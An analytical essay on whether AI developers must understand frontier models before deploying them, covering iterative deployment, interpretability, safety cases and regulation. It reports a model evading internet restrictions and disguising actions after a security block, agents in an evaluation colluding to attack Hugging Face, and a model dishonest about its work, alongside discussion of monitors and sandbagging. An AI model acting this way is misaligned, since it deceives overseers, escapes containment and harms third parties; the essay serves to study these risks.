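In one of Wentworth's examples, a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some errors, but they also stop their programs from reporting others. Customers are no better off, and the executive can no longer see what is wrong. Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, has the same effect. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This removes faults that the raters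 notice and favours faults that they overlook.

People may also fail to ask the right question. Wentworth imagines a person who asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator and gets one that works perfectly, but never asks whether it could be turned into a bomb. Other harms appear too late for a short test to catch. Leaded petrol worked well in engines, and only a large test lasting decades would have revealed its harm to people.

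Wentworth concludes that researchers should concentrate on the cases where trial and error fails, because people will probably survive the others. This is a sensible rule for choosing research, but it does not show how likely those cases are. Suppose trial and error works in nine out of ten possible futures, each with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and fails in the tenth, which has a 50 per cent chance. The total risk is 5.9 per cent, and about 85 per cent of it comes from the tenth future. If trial and error fails in only one future in a hundred, the total risk is about 1.5 per cent, and only about a third of it comes from that future.

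Researchers can also experiment without waiting for real failures, for example by planting faults in small models and trying to find them. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, an October 2025 response, asks whether someone could start with a fairly powerful AI that mostly accepts correction and carefully improve it until it always does. But it says that trying this with a superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail.

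Such a careful approach requires knowing what to measure. The small trial piles Fermi built before his reactor were informative because his team knew from theory which quantity to track. AI researchers have not agreed on such a quantity for alignment, so they cannot tell how close they are to the point where a mistake becomes irreversible.

### A demand for scientific consensus

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". More than 50,000 people have signed it, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

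The statement does not specifically ask for a theory, since scientists could reach a consensus based on a guarantee, a mechanistic explanation or a large body of experiments. In the institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the statement as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, goes further and wants scientists to work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people".

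The press release also describes a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't support that conclusion, since people who want a few regulations, or have no opinion, may not object to a race.

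Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* describes the main objections to the statement. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply opposed superintelligence for ever. He objected to the condition that someone must first show it is safe, because he did not see how existing research could continue under that rule. He also feared that enforcing the rule worldwide would require an organisation with almost unlimited power.

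Tegmark answered that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, accepts that nobody could prove a superintelligence safe and wants developers to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He says the prohibition would cover only systems that might plausibly become superintelligent, so ordinary AI work could continue. This answers much of Ball's first objection, but somebody would have to judge beforehand which systems those are, and the loss that scaling laws predict doesn't show what a model will be able to do.

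In a debate with Ball, which Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball debate ban superintelligence*, Tegmark compared the proposal to the rules for drugs and aircraft, whose makers must satisfy independent experts before selling them. The comparison supports independent judgement, but it doesn't fit well with waiting until safety is certain. Drug trials are acceptable because a bad drug harms only a limited number of people. If a superintelligence's first failure could be irreversible, such a trial would carry the risk it was meant to measure.

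### Learning by deployment

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, rejects the idea that researchers can work out how to make AI safe in advance. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, it says it treats safety as a science by "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive in one jump, which would mean developers could practise for it only by treating weak systems with great caution. It gives this as its reason for holding back its GPT-2 model in 2019. It now expects AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, and concludes that the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

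This conclusion follows only if each system is similar enough to the last for the same lessons to apply. Failures must also be visible and small enough to survive, and developers must be able to correct them before much more capable systems arrive. OpenAI itself calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

MIRI's reply concentrates on the speed of change. Progress is continuous if it follows the trend that people would have predicted from past data, but the trend can still be very steep. Suppose that some measure of a model's abilities doubles every d months, and that developers need r months to understand and correct a new kind of failure. By the time they finish, the newest systems will be

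2^(r/d)

times as capable. If abilities double every four months, a correction that takes two months arrives when the newest systems are about 1.4 times as capable, but one that takes a year arrives when they are eight times as capable. Both cases are equally continuous. OpenAI's argument therefore depends on how quickly it can correct failures as well as on the absence of sudden jumps.

The reply also accuses OpenAI of contradicting itself by predicting both gradual progress and centuries of change in a few years. This is slightly unfair. OpenAI wrote that AGI would eventually change the world more than it has changed since the 1500s, and that this transformation would begin within a few years. It did not say when the transformation would be complete.

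Another critic, Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small. He thought some of OpenAI's new systems might differ too much from earlier ones. He also found it strange that the company would rely less on mathematical proof when it could use every tool available.

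Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, disputed its account of GPT-2. OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one, so he saw the release as an early case of iterative deployment, not a mistake that iterative deployment later replaced. He feared that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless critics had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. MIRI makes a similar complaint in its reply, arguing that a company that says its product might cause human extinction should have to show that it won't.

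OpenAI partly agrees when it comes to the most extreme systems. A note in *Hello World*, the first post on its alignment research blog, says that "obviously, no one should deploy superintelligent systems" without being able to align and control them robustly. It adds that the whole field may need to slow down as it approaches systems that can improve themselves. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman (2026) likewise expects periods when OpenAI and others will have to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also thinks AI's behaviour will become harder to predict.

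These concessions leave a narrower disagreement. OpenAI expects to learn how to control a superintelligence by building the systems that lead up to it, and hopes those systems will help with the research, though it says this is "not yet proven". MIRI replies that an AI capable of solving alignment may also be capable of causing a catastrophe. Nobody knows whether solving alignment takes less capability than causing a catastrophe, or how much less. If Altman is right about unpredictability, this will become harder to learn from the behaviour of earlier systems.

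### Anthropic's middle position

Anthropic, a rival company founded by people who left OpenAI, argues that safety researchers need access to the most capable models. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that AI might have as large an effect as the industrial and scientific revolutions, and that the company isn't confident this will go well. Its main reasons for needing access, quoted in a critical post called *What could be more topical on the EAF*, are that the most serious problems "might only arise with near-human-level systems" and that some safety methods work only on large models. According to *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, a summary posted to an online forum, the company wants research that would be useful whether alignment turns out to be easy or extremely hard.

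This argument supports building advanced models and experimenting on them, but it doesn't by itself justify releasing them to the public. However, a company that needs to pay for its next model has an obvious reason to sell the current one. *The Checklist*, an essay from inside Anthropic, says that the company's ability to do safety work depends largely on its access to frontier technology. By that reasoning, falling behind competitors is a safety problem. If every developer reasons the same way, they will all rush to build the systems they are worried about.

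Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for urgency in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He expected that systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He considered it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work" because they would have so much autonomy. Watching a model's behaviour is not enough, because a deceptive system would behave well when people were watching. Amodei compared relying on this to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists.

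His solution is mechanistic interpretability, which he hopes will provide something like a brain scan for AI. Researchers at Anthropic had found over 30 million "features" in one medium-sized model, each a combination of neurons that corresponds to a concept. They had also traced a few "circuits", in which features affect one another. For example, when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with the idea of a capital to produce "Austin".

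In another experiment, one team deliberately gave a model a bad tendency, and several other teams tried to work out what was wrong with it. More than one succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. This is promising, but those teams knew there was something to find. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be 3 per cent at most.

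The weakest part of his case is the timetable. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in very advanced models within five to ten years, or by 2030 to 2035. Anthropic had a more ambitious goal of detecting most problems by 2027. If the longer estimate is right, powerful AI could arrive several years before interpretability can reliably diagnose its problems. He proposed export controls on chips to give democratic countries a lead of one or two years over China, so that they could use part of it to wait for interpretability to improve. Even a two-year wait would be too short if powerful AI arrived in 2027 and interpretability took until 2030.

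Amodei replies that partial progress helps, because every advance makes faults easier to find. That is reasonable, but it changes the claim. A partial scan can reveal that a model is dangerous, but if it covers only a small part of the model, finding nothing is weak evidence that the model is safe. The essay also doesn't commit Anthropic to holding back a model until the method works.

### OpenAI's long-running model

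In July 2026 OpenAI described a case that tests these positions. It had built a general-purpose model that could work alone on a problem for very long periods, and its staff had begun using the model under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the staff saw failures the company's evaluations had missed.

In one case, the model was told to share its results only inside the company, but other instructions for the same task mentioned a public website. The model spent about an hour getting around the restrictions on its internet access so that it could post the results there. Earlier models had stopped at such barriers. In another case, the model tried to obtain private answers that other systems had submitted to the same problem. When a security check blocked it, the model disguised what it was doing and tried again.

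OpenAI paused access to the model. It then built new evaluations from the failures and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that can pause the work and that checks whole sequences of actions, because each action might look harmless on its own. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

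OpenAI concludes that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The failures did little harm, and the company responded before giving more people access. No theory had predicted the failures, and the evaluations would probably have kept missing them if nobody had used the model for long tasks.

On MIRI's premises, the same facts are alarming. The model behaved in ways its predecessors had not, as people should expect if lessons from weaker systems carry over badly. It also got past a barrier meant to contain it. OpenAI soon withdrew the public post, but others had already copied the method and built on it. Nobody was hurt, because the method was only a faster way to train a small language model, but OpenAI could not have taken back something dangerous either.

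The case gives mixed support to Amodei's argument. The model described how it was evading the security check, both to the user and in its written reasoning, so nobody had to look inside the network to understand its actions. A monitor that reads a model's words would be much less useful against a model that concealed its intentions. Interpretability might help with such a model, but this case does not test whether it would.

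I give OpenAI's reading the most weight for failures of this size and the least for much larger ones. The company learned something it could not easily have learned otherwise. But it has not said how many tasks the model completed after access resumed, so outsiders cannot estimate a failure rate from the clean record.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On the day OpenAI published that report, it discovered a more serious failure. Between 11 and 13 July, attackers had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attackers were probably a large group of OpenAI's own agents.

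The agents were taking part in an evaluation of hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mostly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

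This incident is harder for OpenAI to use as support for its approach, because the harm came from a test. Developers who promise to evaluate a system before releasing it usually assume that the evaluation is safe. If a system can get out of its test environment, testing has some of the same risks as deployment, and a rule that applies only at release comes too late. This gives people who want understanding first a stronger reason to demand it before training and testing too. Defenders of learning by experience can reply that the attack was not a catastrophe and that developers learned from it to isolate their agents better.

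Leaders of the laboratories then began to talk more openly about slowing down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need to defend against the dangers of other AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). He added that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness", and that racing forward regardless of the consequences seemed absurd given the stakes.

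Five days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman agreed and promised to match the commitment. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, though Meta had delayed one of its own models.

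Amodei's position had shifted somewhat since April 2025, when he described AI progress as driven by forces too powerful to stop. Outside evaluators and a slower pace give researchers more time and make it harder for a company to ignore bad results, but they do not require anyone to understand a system before using it.

### The cost of waiting

Even if waiting makes AI safer, some people will die in the meantime of diseases that a safe and very capable AI might have helped to cure. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay in favour of restraint, accepts that people living today would miss some of the benefits of AI if it were delayed.

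A simple comparison shows what the decision depends on. Let V be the value of everything a catastrophe would destroy, including the future benefits of AI, and let b be the cost of another year's delay. If waiting a year lowers the chance of catastrophe by Δp, it is worthwhile when

Δp × V > b.

If V is 50 times b, another year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by more than 2 percentage points. If V is 1,000 times b, the threshold falls to a tenth of a percentage point. People who care a great deal about future generations will therefore accept a long delay for a small gain in safety, while people who mainly want cures for patients alive now may not.

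Waiting is pointless if it does not reduce the risk, however highly people value the future. A developer that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. Amodei thought that if the United States and China reached powerful AI at the same time, their rivalry would make any slowdown essentially impossible. Pachocki's point about defence also suggests that careful developers could leave people exposed if they waited while others did not. These are strong reasons against stopping alone, but weaker ones against a joint and enforceable agreement. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* recommends "building the brakes" now, so that governments and companies can slow down later if the evidence becomes stronger.

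Waiting also helps only if researchers use the time well, and some doubt that theory can advance without the systems it describes. Carnot's theory, for example, explained steam engines that were already in use. OpenAI's earlier models stopped at barriers that its long-running model got past, so someone studying only the earlier models would have had little chance to examine that behaviour. If Anthropic is right that the worst problems appear only near human level, theorists who studied only less capable systems might spend years on the wrong problems.

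On the other hand, researchers still have much to learn from existing models. Anthropic identified 30 million features in a single model, but if Amodei's estimates are right, that left most of the model's concepts unidentified. Theorists still cannot predict the exponent of a scaling law, and they could work on that without training more capable models. A ban on more powerful systems would still allow all this research.

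In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, proposed a much longer delay, which would postpone superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That is about five years later than even Amodei's slower estimate for interpretability. But he based that estimate on progress in 2025, when researchers regularly had more capable models to study, and nobody knows whether they would progress as quickly if they kept studying the same ones.

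## What must developers show before release today?

No government or leading developer currently requires an explanation of how an AI model works before its release. But developers increasingly have to argue in writing that a model is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers call this argument and its evidence a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and carmakers and hospitals have since adopted them.

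### A small safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

Suppose a firm wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The firm's main claim is that no run of improper payments is likely to cost it more than £100,000. It might support this with three smaller claims:

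| Claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can pay out at most £20,000 a day | A machine-checked proof that the payment program enforces the limit | The agent has no other way to send money |
| Fewer than 1 payment in 10,000 is improper | 30,000 test invoices without an improper payment | The agent will treat real invoices as it treated the test ones |
| Staff will catch a run of improper payments within five days | Daily checks caught 90 per cent of planted frauds | Each day's check is independent of the others |

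By the rule of three, 30,000 tests without a failure are enough to support the second claim. If the daily checks are independent and each misses 10% of frauds, all five will miss the same fraud only once in 100,000 times, and five days of losses can't exceed £100,000.

The firm needs a theory of the agent's behaviour to predict how it will handle real invoices from how it handled the test ones. The theory might be a mechanistic explanation of what makes the agent approve a payment, or an empirical law that predicts how its error rate changes between testing and use. The firm has neither, so it makes the test invoices as realistic as it can, sets a low daily limit and keeps checking. How well the checks work also depends partly on the agent's behaviour. If the agent hid every improper payment in the same way, all five checks could fail for the same reason, and the chance of missing the fraud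 could be as high as 1 in 10.

Developers of the largest models have the same problem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that the company relies on proxies because nobody can test a model in every situation, and that how well those proxies generalise is a central research question. In one of its studies, models that often reasoned about how they would be monitored or rewarded heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised people, who had expected models to behave better when they knew they were being tested, as the models that Apollo Research and OpenAI studied in 2025 did. A developer without a theory may therefore not know whether its tests make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. But the models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing them.

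Apollo Research is one of four outside assessors that OpenAI engaged in November 2026. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims that Apollo will assess: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such subversion, that models have not attempted it inside the company, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The claim about detection matters most, because a clean record of internal use would mean little if subversion were undetectable.

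### The proposals of 2024

In 2024 researchers began to work out what safety cases would look like for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) described four kinds of argument. A developer could argue that its system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, or that it is trustworthy even though it could do great harm. For much more powerful systems, a developer might instead rely on the judgement of AI advisers that had earned people's trust.

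The argument that a model is unable to do dangerous things requires the least theory. Testers try hard to get dangerous behaviour out of the model, and if they fail, the developer argues that others will fail too. But this argument stops working as models improve. OpenAI decided in August 2026 that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, so it could no longer use the argument for hacking. An argument that the model is trustworthy would last longer, but it has to cover situations the model has never encountered, and we lack a theory for those.

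*Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, by Marie Buhl and colleagues, also appeared in 2024 and recommended using safety cases in both companies' own rules and government regulation. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) planned to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than those that existed. Its researchers later produced a template for arguing that a model cannot help with cyberattacks and a sketch of a safety case based on control measures.

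Anthropic published three safety case sketches of its own in November 2024, for models that might be capable of sabotage. One relied on control, another on an analysis of what training had rewarded, and the third on mechanistic interpretability, with researchers looking inside the model for signs of harmful plans. Interpretability would have supplied some of the missing theory, but the sketches illustrated possible arguments, and Anthropic did not present them as finished safety cases. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes a requirement in Anthropic's 2025 policy for an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. The requirement applied to models that could do the work of a junior researcher, and the policy did not specify what evidence would be enough.

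### The safety engineers' objections

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think these proposals use the name "safety case" but little of its method. AI researchers justified the idea by pointing to its success in other industries, but that justification no longer applies if they leave out what made it succeed there.

In their view, the main omission is everything that happens before deployment. Safety engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and revise the case until the system is retired. The AI proposals mostly concern the decision to deploy, when a developer can say little more than "we looked for problems and found none." An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, and firing birds into it is only one of many checks. An AI developer could likewise remove dangerous material from the training data, or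 avoid a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

Feakins and colleagues also found weaknesses in the arguments themselves. One template links test results directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without explaining why the results support that claim. Clymer and colleagues suggested turning successful arguments into fixed standards, whereas safety-case regulation traditionally sets a goal and lets each developer argue how its system meets it. Others would write a separate case for each stage of training, which could hide risks that arise from how the stages interact.

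They also warn of "paper safety", when a safety case merely confirms what its writers already believe. This has happened in established industries. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's recently completed safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger. The people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

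Ryan Greenblatt raises a related objection to safety cases for AI. He fears that arguing for a conclusion will distort developers' thinking, and would rather they focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development. The Nimrod shows that people who know the method do not always use it this way, so someone independent needs the authority to reject a bad case.

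Their argument for starting earlier is persuasive, especially since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. But starting earlier does not provide the missing theory. Engineers can design a safer engine because they know how its shape and materials affect how it can fail. AI developers can change the training data, but they often can't predict what else will change. Lee and colleagues add that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. A firm that builds on another company's model may also find that the model has changed without notice. The 30,000 test invoices would then be evidence about a version no longer in use.

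### What OpenAI requires of itself

OpenAI's older rules start from what a model can do. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could open new routes, so safeguards must also be in place during development. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

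These levels depend mainly on capability tests. In 2025 OpenAI still listed deliberate underperformance in tests and the undermining of safeguards as research topics, because its methods for assessing them were immature. Both behaviours could make capability tests misleading.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, the company expects them to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring would add about 20 per cent to the computation being monitored. The detectors use information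 from inside the model, but they do not provide a mechanistic explanation of its behaviour. A detector can learn that some pattern of activity tends to accompany cheating without anyone knowing why.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, covering how training discourages bad behaviour, how the developers contain the model and how they monitor it. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and not to deployment inside or outside the company.

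卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes the checks on these documents. A colleague looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. These rules address some of the York group's criticism because they apply before the finished model exists and give someone the job of disagreeing, although the reviewers are still OpenAI's own executives.

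The guidelines call for an explanation only after something has gone seriously wrong. Researchers should then look for the root cause with experiments, such as removing one part of the training to see whether the behaviour disappears. This is sensible, but it is more like an accident investigation than a condition for release.

Some of the proposals became working rules within weeks. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that by November OpenAI required every research job that runs AI agents to link to an approved safety case. A central system called Control Room can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) then described a safety review that models must pass before moving from research to internal use, and again before release. In it, OpenAI admits that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so during research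 it relies heavily on containment, and it trains frontier models without live internet access.

Test results can still stop a release. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model was less honest about what it had and had not done, and sometimes went beyond its task without asking permission. OpenAI did not need to explain why the model did worse in order to withhold it. The comparison could show that the new model was worse, but a better result would not have shown that either model was safe enough.

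The outside assessors may make such decisions easier to check. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

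OpenAI has since suggested common rules for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), it wants every company to prove that its safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If L is the average loss per token, perplexity is

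e^L.

A model with a loss of 2 has a perplexity of about 7.4, which means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between about seven equally likely tokens. Companies can use scaling laws to predict loss before training, so in principle they could tell in advance when a model would cross a limit. But Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

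### What Anthropic requires of itself

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Version 3 relies on a public roadmap of safety goals and on Risk Reports, in which the company assesses its models' dangers and explains its safeguards. The reports are documented arguments, much like safety cases. But according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

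Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records what happened to the goals in the roadmap. One was to assess the behaviour of each significantly more capable model before public release, using interpretability to learn more than behaviour alone would reveal. Anthropic was only moderately confident about the interpretability work and warned that it might not be finished before a new model's first release. Anthropic could also allow temporary internal use before completing an assessment.

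By October 2026, all of Anthropic's recent system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, included evidence from interpretability. The company had also tested its assessment methods on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. It then retired the goal while it reconsidered which alignment goals would be most effective. Anthropic's rules give mechanistic evidence the largest role of any company rules described here, but the company has not committed to having a mechanistic explanation of a model before releasing it.

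Anthropic has made clearer progress against misuse. It built an automated system to find ways around the filters that block help with biological weapons. The system beat the best human entries from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses, in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. This is strong evidence that the system is good at finding one kind of failure, and building it did not require a theory of the whole model.

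### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. Developers must test these models, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office a report on each new model, including why they judge its risks acceptable and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The report is close to a safety case. The code requires test results and an argument, but it does not require developers to explain the mechanism behind a model's behaviour.

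California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. They choose their own thresholds and do not have to convince a regulator that the model is safe enough, but a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million.

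In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, separate from its Preparedness Framework, to explain how its practices fit the Californian law and the European code. As TensorFeed points out, the new document contains the legally enforceable part of OpenAI's safety rules, while the Preparedness Framework goes further. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models and, in some cases, models OpenAI uses only internally, where the risk is that they could get around human oversight.

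### How aviation differs

Nobody can test software for long enough to confirm aviation's one-in-a-billion target, so regulators examine how engineers developed it. Under the usual standard, DO-178C, the engineers of the most critical programs must trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it, and all code back to a requirement, so that an inspector can find out what any line is for. Their tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

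This approach doesn't work well for neural networks. In SmartCredit, the imaginary bank program, no requirement corresponds to any single weight. The code that runs the network is mostly a short set of repeated multiplications and additions, so testing it on a few applicants would run nearly all of it. Those tests would satisfy the rule about code but reveal almost nothing about who gets a loan.

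In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed guidance for machine learning in aviation, building on its guidance from 2024. Under the 2024 guidance, developers have to define the conditions in which a network will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and verify the network both after training and after installation. They also have to provide explanations suited to the people who build, use and investigate the system. This is less than a full mechanistic explanation, but more than frontier developers have to provide.

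The 2024 guidance also calls for numerical bounds on how well the network will generalise, which are hard to make useful. Under the bound based on Vapnik and Chervonenkis's work, a family of rules with a VC dimension of 1,000, trained on ten million cases, could still have an error rate 3.3 percentage points higher on new cases than on training cases. A newer bound might be tighter, but nobody has one that comes close to a billionth for a realistic network.

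Formal verification has had some success with small networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues studied 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, from an experimental system for keeping drones from hitting other aircraft. They proved that certain networks obeyed particular rules for every input within a given range, and found an input for which one network broke a rule. Testing could have found that input only by luck. But frontier models have billions of weights, and there is no comparably exact list of rules for them to obey.

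The following comparison covers what developers have to provide before they can proceed, except where it says otherwise:

| Rules | Test results | Documented argument | Explanation of mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training guidelines | Yes | Yes | Only after a serious incident |
| Anthropic's policy and roadmap | Yes | Yes, in Risk Reports | Partial evidence, with no duty to wait for more |
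| EU code of practice | Yes | Yes | No |
| California's SB 53 | In summary | A general framework, but no case that each model is safe | No |
| Airliner software (DO-178C) | Yes | Yes | Yes, from each requirement to the code |
| EASA's machine-learning proposal | Yes | Yes | Partial, suited to each audience |

Aviation regulators can be strict because an engineer who can't justify a neural network can usually use conventional software instead or leave the decision to a pilot. No conventional program can do what a frontier model does, so applying aviation's rules to these models would effectively ban them until researchers had a much better theory. Neither the European nor the Californian legislature has chosen to do that.
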